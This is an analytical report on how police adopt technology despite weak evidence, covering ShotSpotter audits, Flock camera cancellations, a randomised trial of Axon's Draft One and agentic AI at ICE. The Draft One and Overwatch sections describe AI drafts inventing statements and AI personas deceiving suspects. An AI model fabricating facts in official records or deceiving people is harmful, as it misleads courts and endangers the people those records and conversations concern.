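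Chicago's police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. The inspector general's office found that 4,556 of the responses, or 9.1 per cent, turned up evidence of a gun crime. Among the 41,830 alerts for which the police had recorded an outcome, the share was 10.9 per cent. The office could match only 2.1 per cent of alerts to a documented street stop, though it found another 1,366 stops that might have been connected.

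The office also found that some officers cited frequent gunfire alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down, which fits what Lum, Koper and Willis found about new tools and old habits. The system was already under scrutiny in Chicago because an alert in March 2021 had led to the fatal police shooting of a 13-year-old boy, PBS reported.

SoundThinking replies in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, and that officers may find nothing because the gunman picked up the shell casings or witnesses would not talk. This is a fair objection to treating nine alerts in ten as false. But it also makes the company's own false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent hard to accept. If officers usually find nothing whether or not a gun was fired, a rate that low probably counts only the mistakes that someone noticed.

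The company's contract with New York's police shows how such performance figures can mislead. From 2022 it required a score of at least 90 per cent, using this formula:

score = alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises).

In Manhattan in January 2022 there were 102 alerts, 18 missed shootings and 2 wrongly dismissed ones, so the score was 102 ÷ 122 = 84 per cent. False alarms raise the score because they count as alerts. If the company had sent another 100 alerts for fireworks, the score would have been 202 ÷ 222 = 91 per cent, which would have met the target.

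The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* used a different measure, the share of alerts after which officers confirmed a shooting. In the months sampled, that share was only 8 to 20 per cent. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122, judged 47 unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. They spent 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm. Officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than after 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, but the difference in previously published figures was about five minutes.

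The police objected that later investigation might confirm more of the shootings, although they kept no record of how often this happened. William Bratton, who had introduced CompStat in New York, wrote the company's reply with two co-authors. *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024) cited a week in which shootings were 50 per cent higher than a year earlier and urged the city to use every tool possible. One week's rise is a reason for concern, but it does not show whether the alerts help.

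The auditors concluded that the available data did not support renewing New York City's ShotSpotter contract. In February 2025 the comptroller sent the renewal back because of procedural flaws. The audit played no part in that decision, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025). Thirteen days later SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million.

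### Whether the alerts reduce gun crime

A study of Chicago and Kansas City, led by Eric Piza of Northeastern University, measured more than the number of confirmed alerts. It found that police got to shootings faster and recovered more evidence, but fatal shootings and other gun crime did not fall, and police did not solve more cases (WBEZ, 2024). These results may be enough for a city that mainly wants to collect guns and casings, but they are much less than the reduction in gun violence that cities expected when they bought the technology.

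The system also misses many shootings. Type Investigations (2024) found that it detected about 78 per cent of shootings in its Chicago coverage area over 20 months, below the 90 per cent the contract required. In 2023, more than 100 fatal shootings there produced no alert. In Detroit, a brief from the University of Michigan (2026) concluded that a year after installation, the system alerted police to gunfire no more than residents did. Detroit's council still voted 5–4 in June 2026 to extend the contract for nine months, its third approval by that margin, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate* (2026).

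### Chicago's exit

Brandon Johnson promised to end Chicago's ShotSpotter contract when he ran for mayor in 2023, and he did so in September 2024, although many council members wanted to keep it. Opponents had good arguments from the inspector general's findings, but those findings had been public for three years by then.

Johnson later defended the decision by citing the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. The analysis found that responses to the most urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost the sensors, and suggested that officers who no longer had to respond to alerts could attend to those calls.

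But response times improved across the city. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* puts the improvement in areas that never had sensors at 2.04 minutes, which leaves a difference of about 2.2 minutes between those areas and the ones that lost them. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* adds that the city records response times unreliably. The researchers had also compared the six months before the shutdown with the six months after it, which fall in different seasons. When they compared the same nine months of 2024 and 2025, response times in areas that had lost the sensors improved by 2.36 minutes. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* reports that the study's author told the council he had not meant to imply that the shutdown caused the change.

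Chicago may yet return to gunshot detection. In May 2026 Johnson's administration was considering bids from other companies, the Miami Herald (2026) reported, though the search had stalled by June.

### The spread of Flock cameras and the backlash

About a fifth of American police agencies had licence plate readers in 2014. By February 2026 Flock alone had contracts with more than 5,000 agencies, according to Michigan Public (2026), equal to nearly a third of the country's police departments and sheriffs' offices. Flock started in 2017 and built its whole network after Lum, Koper and Willis judged in 2016 that studies had not established whether readers helped police solve more cases or reduced crime.

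The backlash against Flock Safety came from how police used its data. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that an officer in Lufkin, Texas, faced 100 felony charges for misusing Flock information, and that eight officers in DeKalb County, Georgia, abused the system. In Los Angeles, an audit found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because the cameras had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. Many residents also feared that federal immigration agents were searching local records. Woodburn, Oregon, ended its contract after an audit revealed that these agents had accessed its records.

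Some of the anger at Flock, which makes license-plate readers, began with another company's advertisement. In early 2026 Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, ran a Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost dogs, then cut its ties with Flock amid the outcry. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that several cities also cut ties, even though Flock had nothing to do with the advertisement.

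By February 2026, at least 30 localities had ended or cancelled Flock contracts. The Institute for Justice counted 284 cancelled plate-reader contracts, nearly all with Flock, between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. More than 80 of them were cancelled in September 2026. The list leaves out cities that only paused their cameras or switched supplier, but at least two places appear on it twice. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also counts suspensions. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off the city's cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), a page on the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

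These exits are numerous, but 284 is less than 6 per cent of 5,000, and some cities have kept the technology but bought it from another vendor. KTTZ (2026) reported in August that Denver had replaced Flock with Axon, and that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company would add seven times as many customers in 2026 as it lost. A Flock spokesperson told TechSpot (2026) that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one. Flock did not publish the numbers behind either claim, and both came before most of the autumn cancellations. Flock may therefore still have been gaining customers overall in the summer, even as its reputation collapsed.

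### How often results decide

The table sorts the exits by their main stated cause. Many had more than one.

| Main cause | Licence plate readers | Other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Weak results alone | Salida, Colorado | No clear case |
| Cost or unreliability | At least a dozen places, including Itasca County, Minnesota | TSA's trace portals |
| Lawsuit | Cumberland, Rhode Island | Pasco County's list of likely offenders |
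| Scandal or disaster | Chesterton, Indiana, after alleged misuse by an officer | The fake bomb detector in Iraq |
| Public opposition or political change | Most of the places that gave a reason | ShotSpotter in Chicago |

Among the 284 cancellations, Salida was the only place to give a lack of results as its sole reason, and the Institute for Justice mentions no controlled study in that case. A few other places cited weak results along with another reason. Bland County, Virginia, for example, cited legal uncertainty and the small number of stolen cars its readers had recovered. None of the programmes from CompStat to airport screening ended because of a controlled evaluation alone.

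State governments forced some of the cancellations. In late August 2026, Texas's governor stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida barred plate readers from state highways. Both states have Republican governors, while many of the earlier cancellations had come in liberal cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts. At least eight Florida cities and counties then dropped Flock because of the state's decision.

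Evaluations can still matter because opponents can cite them. Auditors in both Chicago and New York found that officers could confirm only a small share of ShotSpotter alerts. Chicago elected a mayor who had promised to end the contract, while New York's police renewed theirs. Since the evidence was similar, politics probably explains the different outcomes.

Officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. A sheriff whose cameras have produced little may say he listened to residents rather than admit a poor purchase. The Institute for Justice, which opposes how police use license plate readers, may also be quicker to record complaints about privacy than about performance. But some cities gave up cameras they believed were useful. When Tempe, Arizona, shut off its system in August 2026, officials said it had helped the police (Stieber, 2026, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock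 cameras*).

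## AI-written police reports and the tests of their benefits

In April 2024 the body-camera maker Axon announced Draft One, a product that uses generative AI to draft police reports from a camera's audio. Generative AI models produce text, images or code on request. Hundreds of American police departments now use Draft One (Fradella and White, 2026, *AI is writing police reports*). Axon sold it mainly as a way to save officers' time, and a department can measure time saved far more easily than a fall in crime. A randomised trial began within weeks of the announcement.

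### From camera audio to a signed report

After an incident, Axon's software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. A language model then turns the transcript into a narrative with a standard structure, covering the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and the grounds for suspicion. The draft contains gaps for the officer to fill and sometimes a deliberate mistake, to check that the officer is reading it. In Aurora, Colorado, officers paste the draft into a Word document, revise it and move it into the department's records system, a spokesman told Westword, a Denver newspaper. The officer signs the result and is responsible for all of it.

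Rival products use different source material. Truleo, for example, lets an officer dictate an account by voicemail. Hertfordshire's police in England have tried ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse.

Errors can enter at every step. Noise, accents or other voices can cause mistakes in the transcript. In Utah, a film playing in the background of one recording led the draft to say that the officer had turned into a frog. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that a different film might have produced a more dangerous error, because nobody would have noticed it.

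The model can also add things nobody said. In tests at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers told a system that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, and the system wrote that the victim had refused to go. A prosecutor or jury could read a refusal as a sign that the injuries were minor. During a test in Australia, Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, although she said on the recording that there were no threats. An officer caught that mistake. A system that works only from audio also leaves out injuries, gestures and anything else nobody described aloud.

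Officers are supposed to catch all of these problems when they review the report. The Carnegie Mellon team gave experienced officers reports with planted errors, and the officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and no real case at stake, so they might do better at work, though they might do worse at the end of a long shift.

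### What depends on the report

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, lists the decisions a report influences, including whether there was probable cause for an arrest, whether a suspect stays in jail before trial and what plea a prosecutor offers. Nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in most cases no one cross-examines the officer about the report.

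If a case goes to trial, the officer may have to testify a year later and will usually reread the report first. Writing helps people remember, so an officer who only checks a draft will probably remember less. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, also warns that the draft could alter an officer's memory of the event. Body cameras raised a similar problem when departments let officers watch the video before writing, but an AI draft, unlike a video, may contain things that never happened.

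### The trial in Manchester

Axon's announcement quoted an officer from Fort Collins, Colorado, whose department had cut report-writing time by 82 per cent. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, gives the department's averages as 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without, a saving of 65 per cent. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison, and officers may have used the tool for simpler incidents. By October 2026 Axon claimed on its website only that the product halved the time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

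Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and published their analysis plan in advance. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video in May 2024. The researchers then used the department's records system to find when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports.

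The table shows the difference in minutes between the two groups. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Difference with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| 732 that took under four hours | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| 496 that took under one hour | 30 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

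None of the differences is statistically significant. The first row was the planned analysis, but it is of little use because officers left a few reports open for many hours and those reports dominate the average. The second row, which leaves out the longest reports, is more useful. Halving the time would have saved about 25 minutes per report, far outside that row's range. Dropping the longest reports could distort the comparison if the tool affects which reports run long, but the researchers also analysed percentage differences across all 755 reports. The plausible results there range from about 20 per cent less time to about 20 per cent more. A separate comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

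The trial therefore rules out the savings that Axon advertised, but not small ones. Adams and colleagues went somewhat too far when they concluded that departments can expect no time savings. If an officer spends two hours a day on reports, a 10 per cent saving would be 12 minutes a day, or an hour over a five-day week, which many departments would welcome.

The researchers suggest two reasons why faster drafting did not produce faster reports. Many officers already use templates for common offences. They also have to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of property separately, and Draft One only writes the narrative. Suppose a 50-minute report consists of 25 minutes of data entry and 25 minutes of writing. If the software drafts the narrative instantly but the officer takes 15 minutes to check it, the saving is

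(25 − 15) ÷ 50 = 20 per cent.

An officer who skips the review that makes the tool safe saves 50 per cent, so skipping it is the easiest way to achieve the advertised saving.

### Whether the result still holds

The version in the trial used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models write better and probably make up fewer details. The Manchester officers were also new to the tool, and all were volunteers from a single department. The trial therefore doesn't settle how well the 2026 product works.

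There is little newer evidence. The ACLU quotes a list of independent evaluations by Ian Adams, the trial's lead author and a former police officer, and it contains no later trial of Draft One's speed. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams said that more and more agencies had found the same result when using the tool themselves. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that Anchorage's police tested it for three months and found no significant time saving, because reviewing the reports took up some of the time gained.

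*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that ADA, the tool tested in Hertfordshire, added an average of 18.5 minutes per incident. It added 54 minutes to incidents that led to an investigation and 14 minutes to those that involved no crime. The pilot did not assign the tool at random, the police supplied the figures, and the tool was a first version that the developers have since rebuilt. Longer calls may also mean that officers took more care. The evaluators called the evidence on productivity inconclusive and supported further testing.

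Doctors' use of similar software may be the best guide to what a mature product can do. In a 2026 study on Adams's list, AI tools that write up medical consultations saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. A better model could reduce the time officers spend correcting drafts, but it would not shorten data entry unless the software also filled in the data fields.

### Whether the reports are better

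Axon also claims that Draft One makes reports better, and its internal study found improved terminology and coherence. A newer experiment by Adams and his co-authors tested this with 80 reports from the trial, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. They sent the reports to 92 supervisors from departments across the country, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. The supervisors did not know which reports involved AI, and their guesses were no better than chance.

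The AI reports used longer words and were harder to read. Supervisors rated them about the same overall but lower on accuracy, a drop from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile. The evidence for that drop is weak, because only 20 reports involved AI and the researchers compared six ratings, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. All six ratings were lower for the AI reports, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the ratings were independent. They probably are not, since a supervisor who finds a report confusing may mark it down on everything. The accuracy rating also measures how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained.

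The supervisors approved about 22 per cent of each kind of report, so any accuracy problems they may have noticed did not change their approval rate. This weakens the ACLU's reading of the study as a sign that experienced managers are not fooled by polished AI prose.

### Prosecutors, drafts and disclosure

Some prosecutors have refused to take cases with AI-written reports, while others want police to disclose when they have used the software. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police about an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An error like that may not affect the case directly, but the reporting officer has certified a false report, and defence lawyers can raise it whenever that officer testifies. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan,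 has also urged caution.

Lawyers need the original draft to tell whether a false sentence came from the model or the officer, and EFF found that Draft One does not keep it. An Axon executive replied that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. The comparison is weak because Draft One, not the officer, writes the first version.

Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025, and California's governor signed a stricter one on 10 October. The table draws on the text of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis for the California Legislature, and a summary from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the California bill.

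| Requirement | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Agency has a policy on using AI | Yes | Yes |
| Report states that AI helped write it | Yes | Yes, and names the program |
| Officer certifies the report | Has reviewed it for accuracy | Has reviewed it, and the facts are true |
| Agency keeps the first draft | No | For as long as the final report |
| Agency records who used the AI and which recordings it drew on | No | Yes |

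Under Utah's law, a defence lawyer learns that AI was involved but not which sentences it wrote. In California, the lawyer can compare the draft with the final report and see what, if anything, the officer changed. Both states rely on officers to certify their reports, but the Carnegie Mellon exercise suggests that an officer can read a report carefully and still miss a serious error.

Departments can also switch off some of the software's safeguards, such as the planted mistakes or the requirement for a minimum amount of editing. In 2026 Utah's senate voted 28–0 for a bill that would have made agencies publish which of these settings they use, but according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), it did not become law.

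Evaluators in Hertfordshire expected that keeping drafts would add at least three documents to each case that goes to court. Officers have to list these documents for prosecutors, then redact and supply them on request. Departments that count only the time officers spend writing will miss this extra work.

### Why departments bought it anyway

Staff shortages are the reason departments give most often. Manchester had 249 officers for 271 posts during the trial. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that Axon's chief executive told investors that at least half of a police department's workload was probably automatable, and that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology. A sergeant in Pima County, Arizona, called the first claim absurd. But a chief who cannot fill vacancies has few other ways to get more officer hours, and may accept a testimonial as sufficient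 evidence.

Lock-in from body cameras also made Draft One unusually easy for Axon to sell. Its customers already wore its cameras and stored their video with the company, so they could add Draft One without buying new equipment. Truleo has marketed its product less widely, and fewer departments use it.

Officers often like the tool. A sergeant in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press (2024) that the report on one search for suspects would normally have taken 30 to 45 minutes to write. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial, and 48 per cent of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Adams says they were mistaken, but the trial measured an average, so some officers may have saved time while others lost it. In Hertfordshire, officers with dyslexia reported larger savings than experienced writers,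 who spent longer correcting the drafts. Still, Manchester officers who had never used Draft One rated its speed about as highly as those who had, so expectations probably explain much of the enthusiasm.

No murder or bombing prompted these purchases, and no national grant programme like Britain's seems to have paid for them. Adams and colleagues released their trial results in September 2024, only five months after Draft One's launch, and the hundreds of departments that now have it are still a small fraction of the country's police agencies. The evidence lag is therefore almost certainly negative. Most current users probably bought the tool after the trial had found no benefit, much as departments did with licence plate readers and crime forecasts.

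Poor results have ended some trials of Draft One, which rarely happened with the older technologies. Anchorage decided not to keep it because it did not save enough time, and Manchester dropped it in 2024, according to Techdirt, a technology news site. Anchorage could decide after three months because it was testing one measurable promise and had not yet built its work around the product.

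## Agentic AI in policing and immigration enforcement today

Draft One writes a document for an officer to check. Agentic AI can search several databases in turn, and in some products contact people outside the agency, before anyone reviews its work. Buyers learn little from the label "agentic" because there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026) points out. Sorting systems by how much they do before a person makes a decision is more useful.

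| Level | What the system does | In use in 2025–26 | On trial or advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Drafts or summarises | Police reports, summaries of tips | More of the same |
| Two | Searches many databases and proposes leads | Maps of possible deportation targets | Agents that search a department's case files |
| Three | Acts outwardly: answers callers, sends drones, messages suspects | Chatbots for non-emergency calls | AI personas that chat with suspects |
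| Four | Produces a result that leads to coercion without a person deciding | No clear case, though one face-matching app comes close | No clear case |

The level depends partly on the agency's rules. A face match is at level two if an officer treats it as a lead, and at level four if the agency tells officers to treat it as final. A system can reach a high level without being agentic in the strict sense, since a face search takes only one step.

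### How many police agencies use AI

In April 2026 the National Policing Institute, which ran the 1999 CompStat survey as the Police Foundation, invited police leaders to a meeting in San Francisco. The institute reports in *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) that 83 per cent of the agencies there had formally deployed at least one AI tool. Sixty-one per cent had a person or committee in charge of AI, and 44 per cent had provided no AI training.

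These figures come from a very small and unusual group. Microsoft, which sells AI, co-hosted the meeting and helped to pay for it. The participants came from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast. None of the three percentages fits a count of 13, but all of them fit 18:

- 15 ÷ 18 = 83 per cent
- 11 ÷ 18 = 61 per cent
- 8 ÷ 18 = 44 per cent

The institute therefore seems to have counted people rather than agencies. With 18 respondents, one different answer would change a figure by more than five percentage points.

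The institute found lower use of AI when it polled 217 law enforcement staff at a conference on police accreditation. *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) reports that 38 per cent said they were using AI, 32 per cent were testing or evaluating it, and 20 per cent were not using it. This is a better sample than the San Francisco meeting, but agencies that seek accreditation are probably better organised than most, and several people may have answered for the same agency. Attendees also described using AI for emails and press releases, so some of the 38 per cent may not have been using it for police work.

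Neither survey measured agentic AI. The institute quotes a Google Cloud survey of government in general, in which 55 per cent of public sector leaders said their organisations used it. The institute adds that law enforcement is "not behind that curve", but its only evidence about police was its own meeting. Figures that Microsoft presented there suggest caution, because 57 per cent of public sector agencies worldwide had several AI trials under way but only 12 per cent had moved those projects into routine operation.

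### AI that nobody approved

Official counts also miss officers who use AI without permission. An officer might paste a case narrative into a free chatbot on a personal phone to tidy up the writing. The agency has no record of this, confidential details have left its systems, and a defence lawyer has no way to find out. One leader at the San Francisco meeting said of officers, "They may not be using it with anybody's approval." Several other leaders had discovered AI in daily use at their agencies without formal approval. Canadian police had started using Clearview AI's facial recognition in much the same way.

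Few rules directly address police use of unapproved AI. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, looked for statewide or national police guidance on the subject and found none. The June 2026 edition of the FBI's security rules for criminal justice records mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malicious software. The FBI's general limits on sharing these records may still cover some chatbot use, but officers would have to work that out themselves. The Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI applications on its devices, and the Illinois State Police bars staff from entering criminal justice or personal information into public AI systems, but each rule applies only to that agency's own employees.

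Nobody knows how common unapproved use is. Handlogten, a retired public safety lieutenant, is running a survey that asks about it, but he will not finish collecting the first round of data until February 2027.

### Summaries and case searches in police departments

Report drafting is the best-known use at level one, but departments also use AI to summarise material they already hold. Mark43, which supplies software to more than 300 public safety agencies, sells a tool called BriefAI that summarises cases for investigators and supervisors. The company told Stateline that dozens of agencies were "using, testing out or evaluating" its AI features (*Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*). That count doesn't separate departments that use the features every day from those that have only seen a demonstration.

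Some agencies can now build tools without a supplier. A deputy at the San Diego County Sheriff's Office spent two weekends building a program that transcribes interviews, with AI helping to write the code. The office now uses it and expects it to cost less than $100,000 a year. The office has about 80 technology staff, so few departments could copy this. But if AI makes such tools cheap to build, more of them will reach officers without a contract or a council vote, and outsiders will find them harder to count.

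AI can also review body-camera footage, which supervisors have too little time to watch. The National Policing Institute describes a project that scored thousands of videos and found that 93 per cent of officers' contacts with the public met or exceeded performance standards. The institute says such scores closely match those of human raters. It and a commercial partner offer this kind of analysis to police agencies, so it has an interest in the result.

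A search agent at level two would work differently. Suppose a detective asks who might have robbed a shop. From that one question, the agent could pull plate readings from nearby cameras, look up the cars' owners, check which owners have similar cases on record, search jail phone calls for mentions of the shop, and return a ranked list of names with reasons. The detective would see the list but not the intermediate searches.

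Police products of this kind are mostly still on trial or newly on sale. In early 2026 the start-up Longeye and 12 agencies were testing software that lets detectives search hours of jail calls, interviews and police footage (Axios, *What AI means for the future of policing*, 2026). Motorola Solutions (2026) launched a set of assistants that combine 911 audio, camera footage and other data from across an agency. Axon expanded an assistant that gives staff access to their agency's data and announced Axon Vision, which watches live video and alerts staff, who then check nearby cameras (*Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026*, 2026). A product notice in Police Chief Magazine's *Exposition* (2026) presents Genesis, from the digital forensics company Cellebrite, as "agentic AI" for detectives. These announcements provide little evidence of what detectives use, because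 they describe what companies hope to sell.

Such agents also need connected data, which many police departments lack. Arkansas is building a shared platform to link its police agencies' records and support AI analysis. The FBI has far more technical staff than a typical department but is still hesitant about agents. Its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said in May 2026 that staff get excited about them and "then we come back to reality", because the commercial tools are not transparent enough.

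### Immigration enforcement's search systems

Immigration enforcement has moved faster than local policing. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed more than 200 active AI uses in its January 2026 public inventory, nearly 37 per cent more than in July 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that 25 of the new uses belonged to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds, arrests and deports people inside the country. Central buying makes this speed possible, as it did with TSA's body scanners.

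Some of ICE's tools are at level one. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model summarises tips from the public so that staff can find urgent ones sooner.

ELITE, which ICE bought from the data-analysis company Palantir, is at level two. 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, based on internal ICE material, describes a map of potential deportation targets. The map can show a dossier on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. The addresses come from many sources, including the federal health department. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live.

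DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the official entry for the same system, describes it much more narrowly. ICE began using ELITE in June 2025. The system's language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers review the results before acting. On that basis, DHS decided that ELITE is not a "high-impact" use of AI, the category that requires extra safeguards.

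Both descriptions can be accurate, because DHS assessed the language model and 404 Media described the whole system. Reading an address from a warrant is clerical, but mapping thousands of such addresses helps to decide which neighbourhood officers visit. An assessment of the AI component alone can therefore miss most of the system's effect.

The federal definition makes such exemptions easy. A use is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, as Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains. Law enforcement uses are high-impact by default, but officials can remove them from the category by finding that the AI only supports a human decision. DHS classed 51 active uses as high-impact and removed another 46, many of them at ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Under this definition,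 officials can exempt almost any level-two tool from the extra safeguards as long as an officer makes the final decision.

Dustin Goetz, ICE's chief information officer, said in May 2026 that the agency used few AI agent features and was "not planning on it". But 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* reports that ICE had already paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87, which sells "AI agents" that trace people and map their families and associates. Biometric Update's *ICE's contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* calls the contract modest in value but close in purpose to ICE's other purchases. Goetz may have meant only the software that ICE runs itself, or may not have counted this product as an agent. It is unclear how much ICE relies on the service.

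ICE has published one performance figure. Matthew Elliston, an assistant director, said that when its Palantir targeting system identifies a location, officers leave with "somebody in handcuffs" four times out of five. The rate with the previous system was about 30 per cent. If both figures are right, the new system is much better at leading officers to people they will arrest. But the person arrested may not be the one they were looking for, and an arrest counts as a success even if it was unlawful. The rate could also be high in a block with many immigrants even if most of the addresses were wrong.

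### What officers did with the leads in Oregon

A court case in Oregon gives a rare view of how officers used these tools. In October 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn arrested a woman whom the court calls M-J-M-A-. She and another plaintiff sued over warrantless arrests. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the officers' testimony and Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's findings.

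One officer compared ELITE to Google Maps. It plotted people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration system, even by someone who had since become a citizen. According to the testimony, its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". This is hard to reconcile with Elliston's 80 per cent, unless he was counting arrests of people the system had not named. Elliston may also have been describing a different Palantir product, or a later version.

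In Woodburn, a team acting on the field office's intelligence went to an apartment complex, picked number plates at random and had a colleague check them. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face using another app, Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure whether it was her. A second search returned someone else, and the officers still detained her.

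A member of another team testified to a verbal order to aim for eight arrests a day. Checking a doubtful lead takes up an officer's time, and rejecting it does not help meet such a target.

The judge barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless an officer first finds that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. The ruling is preliminary, and the government appealed in April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. It concerned officers' failure to assess the likelihood of escape more than the apps' accuracy. Arrests based on a perfectly accurate map would have had the same legal defect, because an address does not show whether someone is likely to escape.

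### Chatbots, drones and undercover personas

Examples at level three, where a system acts outwardly, are scarcer. The clearest is in St. Louis County, Missouri, where police use chatbots to sort non-emergency calls and questions from the public. Such a bot can save staff time at little risk if it passes doubtful cases to a person. But it could treat an urgent call as routine, and a department will find such errors only if it reviews the calls the bot did not pass on. Montgomery County, Maryland, was still exploring a similar use when Stateline asked.

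Drones are harder to classify. The council in Maui, Hawaii, approved $1.7 million for police equipment that includes cameras and drones with AI support. The system is at level two if the software only helps a pilot watch the video, and at level three if the software chooses where to send the drone. The announced purpose, to assist with monitoring and emergency response, could fit either level.

Massive Blue sells Overwatch, which creates online personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. 404 Media's *This College Protester Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* published part of the company's presentation to Texas's state police. Overwatch had not led to any known arrests by the summer of 2024. That may only be because it was new, but buyers have no public evidence of success. A persona can hold many conversations at once, so it could deceive far more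 innocent people than one undercover officer could.

### Mobile Fortify and the approach to level four

Mobile Fortify, the app that officers used in Woodburn, is the system closest to level four. ICE and CBP have used it since May 2025. An officer photographs a person's face or fingerprints in the street, and the app looks for a match in government records. It draws on databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

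In a database of that size, a stranger's face is likely to resemble someone else's. Suppose the app compared a photograph with every image and wrongly matched only one in ten million. It would produce

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120 false matches.

The app may search only part of the database, and such systems usually show only the top few candidates. If the person is not in the records, or the photograph is poor, the top candidate will be a lookalike.

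Police departments that use facial recognition usually tell officers to treat a match as a lead. But ICE officials told Congressman Bennie Thompson, whom Jay Stanley of the ACLU quotes, that an apparent match in the Mobile Fortify app is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. They said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is an alien. The civil liberties groups that signed EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) knew of no other American law enforcement agency with such a policy. Even CBP, which developed the app, does not treat its matches as definitive.

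If ICE officers follow that policy, Mobile Fortify is at level four in the most important respect. An officer still holds the phone and makes the arrest, but the app determines whether there are grounds for it. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration, and his account does not show how often officers have rejected documents because of a match. The Oregon arrest does not fit level four, because the officer knew that the app had not identified the woman.

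404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports testimony, apparently about the same arrest, that both names the app returned were wrong. EPIC's letter also cites the case of an American citizen whom ICE mistakenly judged deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity".

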